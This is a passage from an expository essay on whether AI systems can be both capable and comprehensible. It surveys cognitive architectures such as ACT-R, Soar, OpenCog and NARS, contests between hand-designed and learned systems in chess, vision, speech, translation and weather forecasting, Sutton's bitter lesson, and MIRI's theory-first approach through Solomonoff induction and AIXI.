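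The equation is less well supported outside the laboratory. With S at 1.6, the strength S_ji falls to about zero once a concept appears in four facts and is negative beyond that, so thinking of someone would make it harder to recall anything about them. A modeller can choose a larger S, but it would have to exceed 6.9 to keep the strength positive for a concept that appears in a thousand facts. Fisher, Fegley and colleagues write in *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R* that the account works well for fans of one to four and that little is known about its predictions at realistic scales.

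The formula for B_i also has a known fault. People remember material better when they spread out their practice, but *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) notes that the formula does not capture this spacing effect. The paper fixes this by giving each past use its own weight, while an earlier proposal varied the rate of forgetting. The formula's legibility helped, because researchers could find the wrong term and change it.

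ACT-R as a whole is harder to define completely than its equations suggest. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), an outsider's tutorial, says that no single text fully defines it and that details such as the decay rate vary between sources without explanation. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024) lists a few widely used parameters and mentions dozens more.

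### Simulated pilots and a robot that learns games

Soar's best-known application is TacAir-Soar, a set of simulated military pilots. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in a 1997 training exercise that ran for 48 continuous hours. The pilots coordinated with people and accepted new orders in flight. TacAir-Soar has more than 8,000 rules, and in 2022 Laird still counted it among the largest Soar systems.

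Rosie, a later Soar agent, learns tasks from a human instructor, often in a single teaching session. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe and sudoku, from explanations of the goal, the legal moves and terms such as "captured". Researchers have also used Soar to model human thinking. In one word puzzle, players must find a word that goes with "swiss", "cake" and "cottage" (the answer is "cheese"). A Soar model with a large store of word associations predicted which of these puzzles people find hard, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit).

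### OpenCog, Hyperon and NARS

Two other projects set out to build general intelligence more directly. OpenCog, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel leads, aims at AI "at the human level and beyond". *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes its successor, Hyperon, which keeps its knowledge in one large network called the Atomspace. Links in this network can connect other links as well as individual items. Programs in Hyperon's language, MeTTa, are stored in the same network and can change it. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) describes MeTTa as a system of rules for rewriting the network.

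A common store should make it easier to combine different kinds of reasoning, since they can all work on the same structures. But it also lets a program that rewrites the network rewrite other programs in it, so someone who understood the system when it started might have to study it again after it had run for a while. The 2021 paper does little to show that MeTTa suits human-like thought, and refers instead to a long history of work on earlier versions. A flexible notation is also weak evidence of broad competence, as Cyc's experience with CycL suggests.

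The AI researcher Pei Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, on the assumption that it would never have enough knowledge or computing time, so it treats every belief as open to revision. Each belief has two numbers. Frequency is the share of the evidence that supports it, and confidence, in the usual setting, is *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the amount of evidence. If NARS has data on ten ravens and nine are black, "ravens are black" has a frequency of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.91. If five of the next ten are black, the frequency falls to 0.70 while the confidence rises to 0.95. MYCIN's single certainty factor could not represent frequency and confidence separately.

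*A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021) used NARS in a real-time visual reasoning task, which its authors believed nobody had done before. In 2026 researchers were still working on ways to get knowledge into NARS. *DriftScript* (2026) introduces a programming language for NARS agents, and *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) translates English reasoning problems into NARS's own notation. The translation project also produced a benchmark, but it includes only problems that a version of NARS had already answered correctly, so NARS's success on them is not evidence that it can match a neural network.

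Fair comparisons between the older architectures and neural systems are hard to find. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten of these architectures with modern AI agents but doesn't rank the systems on performance, partly because the two groups have worked on different tasks with different scoring. One Soar project would allow a direct comparison. It aims to build a single agent that learns Atari video games, a standard test for neural networks, and its developers expect the agent to learn orders of magnitude faster than networks trained purely by trial and error. When Laird described the project in 2022, it was "in its infancy", and he gave no scores.

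### Why understood modules did not add up to broad competence

In a published assessment, Laird rates Soar on 15 capabilities that he thinks a human-like agent needs, and gives eight a "yes", five a "partial" and two a "no". The two rated "no" are a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. He concedes that the eight "yes" ratings may be too generous, because a few agents that show a capability don't prove that it works across all tasks. Most of all, he misses an agent that can start from the architecture and some innate knowledge and make itself competent at many tasks. Even Rosie needs close human guidance to get far.

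One reason is that people had to supply so much before the modules could start work. Soar's rules work on symbols, so something has to turn a camera image into statements such as "object 45 is left of object 65". Soar's spatial module does this for properties its designers provided for, but it cannot learn new perceptual categories by itself. For the ACT-R model of the lawyer in the store, programmers entered the learned sentences directly into its memory and put the test words at fixed places on the screen. This doesn't matter in a study of recall times, but a general agent would have to do it all for itself. Part of the problem is the knowledge acquisition bottleneck again, though Laird leaves open whether Soar lacks only the common-sense knowledge or also the means to represent and learn it.

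Connecting the modules was also difficult. If ten modules each needed a direct connection to every other, designers would have to specify 45 connections. Soar and ACT-R avoid this by passing nearly everything through working memory, so each module needs only one. But whatever one module passes to another must fit the format that designers chose for working memory, and details that don't fit are lost. ACT-R's format is especially restrictive, and Laird notes that many ACT-R agents have extra task-specific modules, for example to hold the intermediate results of reading a sentence. Each addition makes the agent more capable at that task but weakens the claim that one fixed set of mechanisms is enough. Learning can't repair a poor connection either, because in both architectures it changes only what the memories hold, not the modules or the links between them.

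I think the limits on learning matter most for legibility.

Chunking turns what an agent can already work out slowly into a rule it can apply at once. The rule about blocks used "on", "clear" and "goal", all supplied by the programmer. Reinforcement learning in Soar, which adjusts numerical preferences according to reward, likewise tunes choices in situations the rules can already describe. Laird reports that Rosie cannot learn new abstract concepts on its own. A neural network, by contrast, forms its own intermediate features in training, and these features also make it opaque. Soar's learned rules stay readable largely because they use a vocabulary people chose. If Soar invented thousands of useful concepts of its own, someone would have to work out what each one meant.

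Defenders of cognitive architectures can point out that Soar was built by dozens of contributors over four decades, a small effort compared with what today's AI companies spend. This helps explain why its agents know so little, though extra labour alone was not enough for Cyc. Defenders can also point out that these systems have used very little computing power. More would let Soar search further ahead and hold larger memories, but its learning methods offer no obvious way to turn extra computing power into new perceptual categories or concepts.

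The reply about different goals is stronger, at least for ACT-R. A model of human memory should be slow and forgetful where people are, so one that recalled every fact instantly would be a worse model. General capability is therefore a poor measure of what most ACT-R users want from it. The reply applies less to Soar, whose developers did aim to build general agents.

### Plans for language-model agents

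Since 2023, researchers have reused these designs in systems that get their broad knowledge from a language model. A language agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and gives it memory, tools and a way to choose its next action. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposes organising such agents like the older architectures, with separate memories, a defined set of actions and a general decision process.

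Fan and Lan examined 42 recent systems and eight general frameworks for running agents, and found that many of their mechanisms resemble those in older cognitive architectures because engineers arrived at similar solutions independently. They also identified combinations of mechanisms that none of the systems had. One is Soar's full response to an impasse, in which the agent recognises what kind of failure has occurred, works on it in a separate workspace and stores the solution as a rule. Fan and Lan propose testing whether this would help.

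*Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) ranks an agent's stored memories with a formula explicitly based on ACT-R's. A memory scores higher if it has often proved useful, was used recently, is important or comes from a reliable source. Contradictions lower its score. The paper calls the formula an "engineering approximation" and does not claim that it matches human memory. An engineer could inspect the scores to see why the agent retrieved one memory rather than another, but how the language model then used that memory would remain opaque.

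Other projects keep Soar and use a language model to supply the missing knowledge. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), language models write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. *CogRec* (2025), a system that recommends products or other items, consults a language model when Soar reaches an impasse and then uses chunking to store the answer as a permanent rule. People can read and test that rule. But when Soar solves an impasse with its own rules, chunking can trace the solution back through each of them. It can't trace an answer through a language model's weights, so the stored rule lacks the reasoning that would show whether the answer was sound.

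## Contests between designed and learned systems, and the bitter lesson

Cognitive architectures and neural networks have rarely been tested on the same task with the same scoring. But designed and learned systems have competed directly, in some cases for decades, in chess, image recognition, speech recognition, translation and weather forecasting. Learned systems now lead in all five, though several of the winners still contain parts that people designed and understand. Those parts are easiest to identify in chess.

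### How a chess engine chooses a move

A chess program, or engine, has two main parts. The search plays through possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those. The evaluation scores the position at the end of each line of play, usually in pawns, by how good it is for White. The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side will pick its best move.

Suppose White can play move A or move B. Black has two replies to A, leading to positions worth +0.3 and +0.5. Black would choose the first, so A is worth +0.3. The engine then looks at B and finds that Black's first reply leads to a position worth −1.0. B can't be worth more than that, so the engine skips the remaining replies to B. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta search. It picks as good a move as checking every line would, and people fully understand how it works. The evaluation is harder to write,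 because someone has to decide what makes a position good.

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched roughly 200 million positions a second at its peak. It also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen notes that it evaluated positions with about 8,000 features, many of them based on experts' analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. One feature applied to a rook whose path up the board was blocked by its own pawn. If the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, and so move out of the way, the rook got about half the value of an open path. Deep Blue's designers considered this feature critical in the second game of the match. Nobody could hold 8,000 features in their head, but people had written each one for a reason they could state, so Deep Blue was largely legible by the standard of understood parts.

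In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which learned its evaluation instead. AlphaZero started with only the rules, played millions of games against itself and trained a neural network on the results. The network also gave each legal move a probability, and AlphaZero spent most of its search on the more probable moves. DeepMind's 2018 paper reports a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the strongest conventional engine. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, while searching about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million. The two programs ran on different kinds of chip, so the match did not isolate the effect of the evaluation.

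### Stockfish changes its evaluation

Stockfish's own developers ran a cleaner test. On 6 August 2020 they added a small neural network as an alternative to the hand-written evaluation, which experts had built from chess concepts and tuned through automated test games. The design, NNUE, came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network takes basic facts about the position as input and was trained on millions of positions scored by a moderately deep search. It thus learned to estimate directly what a search several moves ahead would find.

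Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated *d* Elo points above an opponent should average a score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. By this formula, AlphaZero's match result corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. In 60,000 fast games between the two versions of Stockfish, the one with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. It averaged 0.63 per game, which corresponds to a lead of 92.8 Elo points.

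The developers then doubled the thinking time, gave each side eight processor threads instead of one and played another 40,000 games. The version with the network led by 89.5 Elo, so deeper search did almost nothing to make up for the old version's weaker evaluation. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reported that the new version examined positions at half the speed of the old one, even though a typical move changes only part of the network's calculation and the engine can reuse the rest.

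Later that August the developers kept the network for positions with roughly equal material and went back to the faster hand-written code for lopsided ones, which gained another 20 Elo, according to *Stockfish NNUE*. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was about 130 Elo stronger than its predecessor, an estimate based partly on the project's internal tests (Doggers, *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*). The networks kept improving, and in the summer of 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

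By then the hand-written code was about 250 Elo weaker, according to Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*, so it would average about 0.19 points a game against the network. The figure probably overstates the difference between the two evaluations. In a forum discussion of a similar test, *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE* (Oster and Uski, 2025), Jörg Oster pointed out that the developers had spent years adjusting the search to suit the network, and that those adjustments might not help the older code. The 2020 matches don't have this problem, and the network already led by about 90 Elo in them.

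Stockfish kept the same alpha-beta search throughout. Stockfish 19, the newest major version, is up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18, and its developers say it consistently wins the main engine championships. They trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, scored by a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project modelled on AlphaZero. People still design parts of the network's input. For version 18, the developers added features that mark which pieces are under threat. In version 19, they removed redundant threat features and added features for pairs of pawns.

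The old evaluation in chess engines contained numbers that automated testing had helped to set, but each number belonged to a concept such as king safety, so a programmer could find out why the engine preferred one position to another. The weights of the neural network that replaced it do not belong to such concepts. A user can still see the line of moves the search expects, but can no longer get a breakdown in chess terms of the score at the end of it.

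### Pictures, speech and translation

In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and a program made an error if the right category wasn't among its five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network with 60 million weights that had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best team. The losing programs also learned from examples, but they relied on descriptions of the pictures that people had designed, such as counts of edges in different directions. The winning network learned its own descriptions from the pixels. By 2015 the best networks had brought the error below 4%, and the organisers ended the competition two years later because it no longer separated the entrants.

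From the 1970s onwards, statistical methods displaced speech recognition programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. The standard statistical method, the hidden Markov model, treats speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly the sounds of the language, and learns from recordings how likely each state is to follow another. In 2011 Seide, Li and Yu kept this chain but used a neural network to score how well each slice of sound matched each state. On a standard set of telephone conversations, the share of wrong words fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. As in chess, researchers at first kept the designed procedure for combining the scores and used learning to improve the scores. Many current systems have dropped that procedure and use a single network to convert sound directly to text.

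Machine translation began with hand-written dictionaries and grammar rules. Researchers then replaced the rules with tables of matching phrases that a computer extracted from translated texts. In 2016 Google moved from phrase tables to a neural network and reported 60% fewer errors on average, as judged by people comparing translations of simple, isolated sentences. In 2024 general-purpose language models came first for most language pairs in WMT, the field's annual comparison.

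In all three fields, the systems that neural networks beat in the 2010s were partly learned. The margins therefore show that even limited hand-designed content, such as a fixed description of edges, had become a handicap. They do not measure the gap between neural networks and fully hand-written systems, which had stopped being competitive earlier.

### Weather forecasting

The designed systems for weather forecasting had a much better theory behind them. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in each box will change over the next few minutes. Repeating this many times gives a forecast. Scientists add approximate formulas for anything smaller than a box, such as a single cloud. Nobody has to write down how storms behave, because storms emerge from the equations. These models also benefit from faster computers,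 which allow smaller boxes.

A learned weather model, trained on decades of past weather, takes the state of the whole atmosphere and predicts its state some hours later. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its learned model, AIFS, into regular service on 25 February 2025, alongside its physics-based model, IFS. In its announcement, ECMWF (2025) said a learned forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy usually needed.

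*Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that AIFS errors are typically 5–15% lower than IFS errors for forecasts up to two weeks ahead. For rain and snow, the improvement is about 10%, equivalent to between half a day and a day of extra warning. AIFS is much better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones but tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid boxes are also 31 km wide, compared with 9 km for IFS. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* still calls the physics-based model "indispensable" for fine detail and for processes that link the air with the oceans and land.

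Researchers have disagreed most about extreme weather. Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded that physics-based models were better than learned models at forecasting record heat, cold and wind. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that such comparisons conflate forecasts of the average outcome with forecasts of one possible outcome. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 30% chance of 40 °C and a 70% chance of 34 °C, and the record is 38 °C. The best prediction by squared error is 35.8 °C, which is below the record. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome, so it will sometimes predict 40 °C.

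Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. They tested two learned ensembles on land temperatures in 2022 against the IFS ensemble, with and without a statistical correction. The correction replaces the raw ensemble with a bell curve, using a simple fitted formula to calculate the curve's centre and width from the physics-based forecasts. The main score, CRPS, is ∫(*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*. Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than *x*, *y* is the temperature that occurred, and 1[*x* ≥ *y*] is 1 if *x* ≥ *y* and 0 otherwise. For a forecast of a single value, CRPS equals the size of the error. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

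| System | Improvement on raw IFS, all temperatures (CRPS, 72 hours ahead) | Improvement on raw IFS, record heat (Brier score, 72 hours ahead) | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble (12–120 hours ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext2 (learned) | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| IFS with statistical correction | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| Raw IFS | – | – | 39–45% |

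The learned models clearly perform better. But the correction alone produced more than half of WeatherNext2's overall improvement, and it leaves the forecast about as understandable as before. Part of the neural networks' apparent advantage therefore came from an easily corrected fault in the physics-based ensemble, whose forecasts were too similar to each other. However, the corrected ensemble predicted roughly 40% more heat records than occurred, while both learned models came within about 6% of the right number.

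The test covers only heat in a single year. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a method that puts both kinds of model on the same footing to compare single-value forecasts of temperature, wind, air pressure and rain. Learned models gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings there too. Zhang and colleagues' finding about extremes now looks weak, at least for heat.

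Other hybrids put the learned part inside the physics model. NeuralGCM, which Google researchers published in 2024, solves the equations for large-scale air movement and uses a neural network for clouds and other small-scale processes. Its developers found that its ensemble forecasts were competitive with ECMWF's physics-based ones up to 15 days ahead.

Learned models also still depend on physics-based ones. Every AIFS forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather that ECMWF makes by combining observations with its physics-based model, IFS, and most of the training data was made in a similar way. When ECMWF was preparing to upgrade IFS in 2026, tests showed that the new estimates raised AIFS's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20% (Clare, Hahner and colleagues, *Implementation of AIFS v2*). The team retrained AIFS on a mixture of existing data and five months of trial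 data from the upgraded system, which removed most of the added error, but *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still found temperature errors about 30% higher in parts of the Arctic. ECMWF is developing a model that forecasts directly from observations (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026, *AI-DOP*), which could eventually end this dependence.

An earlier upgrade had exposed a mistake that AIFS had learned. Patches of false rain, which staff called "rain pox", appeared far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) traced them to a change in the soil-moisture estimates and to an unphysical link between soil moisture and rainfall that AIFS had learned in training. The model had performed very well until its inputs changed. In a program of readable equations, someone could have found such a link before it caused trouble. Staff found the one in AIFS only after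 the false rain appeared. They then corrected the soil-moisture estimates and retrained the model to give soil moisture less importance. They have also added hand-written limits, such as a rule that rainfall can't be negative. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) credits such physical constraints with substantially better rain forecasts.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

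In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), draws a general conclusion from the contests in games, speech and vision. He argues that researchers who build their own knowledge into a system get better results at first, but progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. In his view, search and learning win in the long run because they keep improving as computing becomes exponentially cheaper and more plentiful. He concludes that people should build in only the methods of discovery and let the system find the content.

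If Sutton is right, hand-written content has no future in competitive AI. His argument still leaves room for designs that people can understand, because search is one of the two methods he recommends, and people understand search very well. He counts Deep Blue as a victory for search over human knowledge, although Nielsen's description implies that it won by using both.

Six days later the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*.

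### How fast computing gets cheaper

How long a knowledge-based system can stay ahead of a general method depends on how fast the price of computing falls. Suppose the general method needs ten times as much computing to match a knowledge-based system that gains nothing from faster machines. On a fixed budget, the general method catches up in under seven years if the price halves every two years, and in about 66 years if the price halves every twenty.

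Brooks thought growth in computing power was slowing. He cited computer architects who saw the doubling time for computing on a single chip going from one year to twenty. He also objected to how much power learned systems use, since a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts and a human brain needs 20.

The slowdown mattered less than he expected, because AI companies spent more. Nielsen had foreseen this and thought many organisations might soon pay millions of dollars to train a network. The computing available to the largest projects has therefore kept growing, but much of that growth depends on investors' willingness to pay, which could end.

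Nielsen's stronger criticism is that Sutton says which methods win "ultimately" but not when. Nielsen guesses, without claiming any evidence, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. Similarly, a legible design could be competitive for years before a learned one overtakes it, which may be enough for a developer who needs a system by a certain date.

### Whether built-in knowledge levels off

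Chess and Cyc both support Sutton here. In 2020, Stockfish's hand-written evaluation still helped in lopsided positions. Three years later it no longer did, and the developers removed it, along with the decades of chess knowledge it contained. But they then added new knowledge about threats and pawns to the network's inputs, and kept it because it helped.

Brooks gives a similar example from vision. The networks that won at ImageNet used convolution, which applies the same small filters at every point of the picture, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. A layer that applies 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels to a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 1,728 weights, while a layer that connected every input to every output would need about 480 billion for the same number of outputs. People built this structure in because they knew that objects can appear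 anywhere in a picture.

Sutton also mentions convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision networks still use. Later work moved somewhat further in his direction, using extra data to make up for having less built-in structure. In 2020 Google researchers found that a network with much less built-in structure for images did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on up to 300 million.

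Physics seems to be a stronger exception. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become solvable once researchers build the known symmetries into the network. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggests that the bitter lesson applies mainly where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. That would explain why hand-written content failed so early in vision but stayed competitive for so long in weather forecasting. Rezende's suggestion is discouraging for a legible system with broad competence, because most everyday knowledge is more like our knowledge of vision than our knowledge of physics.

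Brooks also calls the claim that learned systems do without human knowledge "sleight of hand", because people design the networks, choose the training methods and label millions of pictures. He is right about the labour, but legibility depends on the form the knowledge takes after training. Someone who labels a picture "stop sign" knows that stop signs are red, but nobody can look up in the trained network whether it has learned this. Brooks describes a network that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error he thinks no person would make.

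### What search and learning need

Search and learning improve with more computing only if the system gets feedback on how well it is doing. In chess, checkmate provides this feedback, and a weather model can check each forecast against the next day's observations. Sutton has since emphasized this condition more. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he credits systems such as AlphaZero with real discovery because they test their own attempts, and that he says a language model which only generates text cannot identify which of its new ideas are good.

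Sutton doesn't see the success of language models as the best confirmation of the bitter lesson, though many people do. In a 2025 interview (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*), he agreed that they use massive computing, but said they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" and will be limited by the amount of text on the internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In July 2026 he left the company Keen to found Oak Lab, which aims to build such a system and run it on about 20 watts, according to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Brooks gives the same figure for the brain. Oak Lab is too new to have shown that its goal is achievable.

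Language models get most of their knowledge from people, but that knowledge is still stored in their weights. The system Sutton wants would probably be even harder to understand. Language models learn from text that people wrote using human concepts, while a system that learned only from its own experience might not need those concepts.

Sutton's deeper reason for leaving content to learning is that he thinks the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex". He thinks researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetry. The physics-based weather models count against the general form of this claim, since a fairly short list of equations produces enormously complex weather. Nielsen adds that people still write operating systems and calculators by hand, and that human insight has sped up the factoring of large numbers far more than faster chips have. However,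 nobody has found a comparable theory of common sense or language, and the contests can't show whether one exists.

### Learned content in designed structures

In nearly all the results, learned content beat content written by hand. When there were plenty of examples and a clear score, training produced better chess evaluations, picture descriptions and weather rules than specialists had written, even where the specialists had decades of practice or a sound physical theory. A system whose content is all written by hand will probably lose on tasks like these.

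The question is less settled for architecture. Chess programs still use alpha-beta search, although the evaluation functions once used with it have been replaced, and adding physical constraints improved a learned weather model. But speech recognition systems also kept the hidden Markov model when they first adopted neural networks, and many later systems dropped it. Designed structure seems to last when it is exactly right, like the rules of chess or the conservation of mass, and to be replaced when it is only a convenient approximation.

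The contests also tested legibility only incidentally. Stockfish's developers compared a readable evaluation written by experts with an unreadable learned one, and kept whichever won more games. They had no reason to put the same effort into a learned evaluation that people could read, so the 90 Elo difference in 2020 shows how much strength Stockfish lost by relying on handwritten chess knowledge. Nobody knows how much of that a learned but readable evaluation would have recovered.

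## Whether a theory of intelligence could yield a capable and comprehensible program

Contests like those in chess and weather forecasting can only compare systems that somebody has built. They don't show whether a better theory of intelligence, which nobody has yet, would let people write a program that matches a large neural network and still explain it part by part. Anyone who expects this has to defend three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. The existence claim is that such a program is possible. The findability claim is that people could discover it and would recognise it when they did. The cost claim is that it would run on computers developers can afford.

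People know how to write a program that plays perfect chess, and a patient beginner could follow it, but no computer could finish running it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained in 1950 how such a program could work in principle. It would search every line of play to the end of the game and score each ending as a win, loss or draw. A laptop can do this in seconds for noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games. Shannon estimated that chess has roughly 10¹²⁰.

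### An argument about quicksort

An exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, shows how people can defend one claim while their opponents attack another. One participant felt sure that somebody could write an ordinary program for general AI that would be as open to inspection as quicksort, a standard sorting method. In its simplest version, quicksort takes the first number in a list, puts the smaller numbers before it and the larger ones after it, and repeats this on both parts. A reader can see from the code that the sorted list will contain exactly the numbers that went in. Another participant, equally sure that such an AI program was impossible, replied that of the many software developers they had interviewed, probably fewer than 5% really understood quicksort, including how slowly it runs on certain lists.

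The bad lists are a fair example of behavior that can be hard to see in code. This version makes about 11,000 comparisons on average to sort a shuffled list of 1,000 numbers. If the list is already in order, it makes 499,500, because each round splits off only one number. This isn't written anywhere in the code, so a reader has to work it out.

But the number of developers who have worked it out doesn't affect whether a comprehensible AI program exists. The first participant replied that those developers probably hadn't tried, then argued that such a program must exist because brains and neural networks build models of the world, so there must be step-by-step instructions for doing it. Such instructions do exist, but that doesn't show that people could understand them, because a trained network already amounts to a list of such instructions and is still opaque. The participant would also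 need to give a reason to think that some equally capable program consists of parts people can explain.

The brain is at most partial evidence that a capable program could be comprehensible. Readers of *Foom and Doom 1*, another LessWrong post, discussed the view that the human cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. If that is right, a fairly compact general learner exists. But nobody can read what a person knows from the connections in her cortex, so the example suggests that a general learner's architecture could be legible, but not its learned content. One reader thought the cortex does roughly the same kind of thing as transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

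In *Goal*, Mayer proposes to look for such a program by having people design the procedures that build a model of the world, instead of growing them through gradient training. The procedures would stay fixed and only the world-model would change. His main critic in the comments, the researcher Steven Byrnes, objected to both ways of supplying facts such as "tires are black". If programmers type them in, he argued, the project repeats Cyc. If a learning algorithm extracts them from raw data, they are unlabeled, and the world-model fills up with entries like "entity 92852384 implies entity 8593483 with probability 0.36".

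Byrnes added that machine learning already has the structure Mayer wants, an understandable architecture whose content is hard to interpret. Mayer answered that designers who understood the learner well enough could force its content into readable forms, much as banning arbitrary jumps makes code easier to follow, whatever the code does. He did not yet have such a constraint to propose. Byrnes expected this approach to gain little. He compared an image classifier of 100 million weights with one written in five million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. At ten seconds a line, reading that program once would take about seven working years, and the reader would still not know what the variables stood for.

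Byrnes thought that a successful design of this kind would probably need orders of magnitude less computing than language models, which would put the transparency tax well below 1. This is a guess, since nobody has written such a program. He counted the lower computing requirement against the project, because it would let many more people run a dangerous system.

### Solving a problem in principle first

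The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the most developed case for starting with theory. Its 2015 post *MIRI's Approach* divides open problems in AI into those that people could solve with unlimited computing power and those they could not. Most AI research tries to make solutions to the first kind practical with limited computing power. MIRI chose the second kind and looked for such problems by asking what would remain unsolved if the task were far simpler.

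MIRI's historical example begins in 1836, when Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine must be a hoax. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move necessarily follows from another. A person was indeed hiding inside the machine, but Poe's general argument failed because, as Shannon showed, a machine can follow fixed steps that examine every possible move. MIRI argues that someone who knew only what Poe knew was not ready to write a practical chess program. Programmers after Shannon had the ideas of a game tree and of working backwards through it, and their practical programs approximate his, which would need too much computation to run.

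MIRI argues that testing alone would not be enough for very capable systems, and it cites a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. They used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, to design a circuit that oscillates. In one solution, the tracks on the circuit board acted as a radio receiver, and the circuit amplified a signal from a nearby computer. It did not use the capacitors a human engineer would have chosen. The researchers would have missed this solution if they had tested designs in a simulation of every feature they considered relevant, because they would not have included radio reception.

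Shannon's precedent supports MIRI's approach only up to a point. His theory covers the search, but a program that stops searching early also needs to evaluate positions, and neural networks now do that part. Chess also has an exact definition of success. A comparable theory of general intelligence might give people an architecture they can understand but still leave nearly all the content to training.

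### A learner that runs every hypothesis

MIRI considers a very large class of problems solved in principle. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed the underlying theory of prediction in 1964, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter later extended it to choosing actions.

Solomonoff's predictor treats every possible program as a hypothesis about what is producing its data, a string of zeros and ones. In simplified form, a program ℓ bits long gets a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so short programs count for more. In an example with three unrealistically short programs, one prints zeros forever (2 bits), one alternates between 0 and 1 (3 bits), and one prints 01010 and then zeros forever (6 bits). Their starting weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. If the data so far is 01010, the first program is ruled out because its second digit is wrong. The alternating program prints 1 next and the remaining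 one prints 0, so the predictor gives 1 a probability of (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/64) = 8/9.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that this method's total loss never exceeds that of any hypothesis in the mixture by more than −log₂ *w* bits, where *w* is that hypothesis's starting weight. This is because the predictor's probability for the data is a weighted sum of the probabilities that all the hypotheses assign, so it is at least *w* times the probability that any one of them assigns. If the alternating program is producing the data, the predictor's total loss is at most 3 bits, even after a million digits.

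Hutter's agent, AIXI, chooses actions by the same means. If we simplify to plans that it fixes in advance, it values a plan *a* at

V(*a*) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))·R_q(*a*),

where the sum runs over all programs *q* that match the data so far, ℓ(q) is the length of *q*, and R_q(*a*) is the total reward that *q* predicts if the agent carries out *a*. The agent then picks the plan with the highest value. Hutter, in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents this as an elegant theory of an optimal agent in an arbitrary unknown environment.

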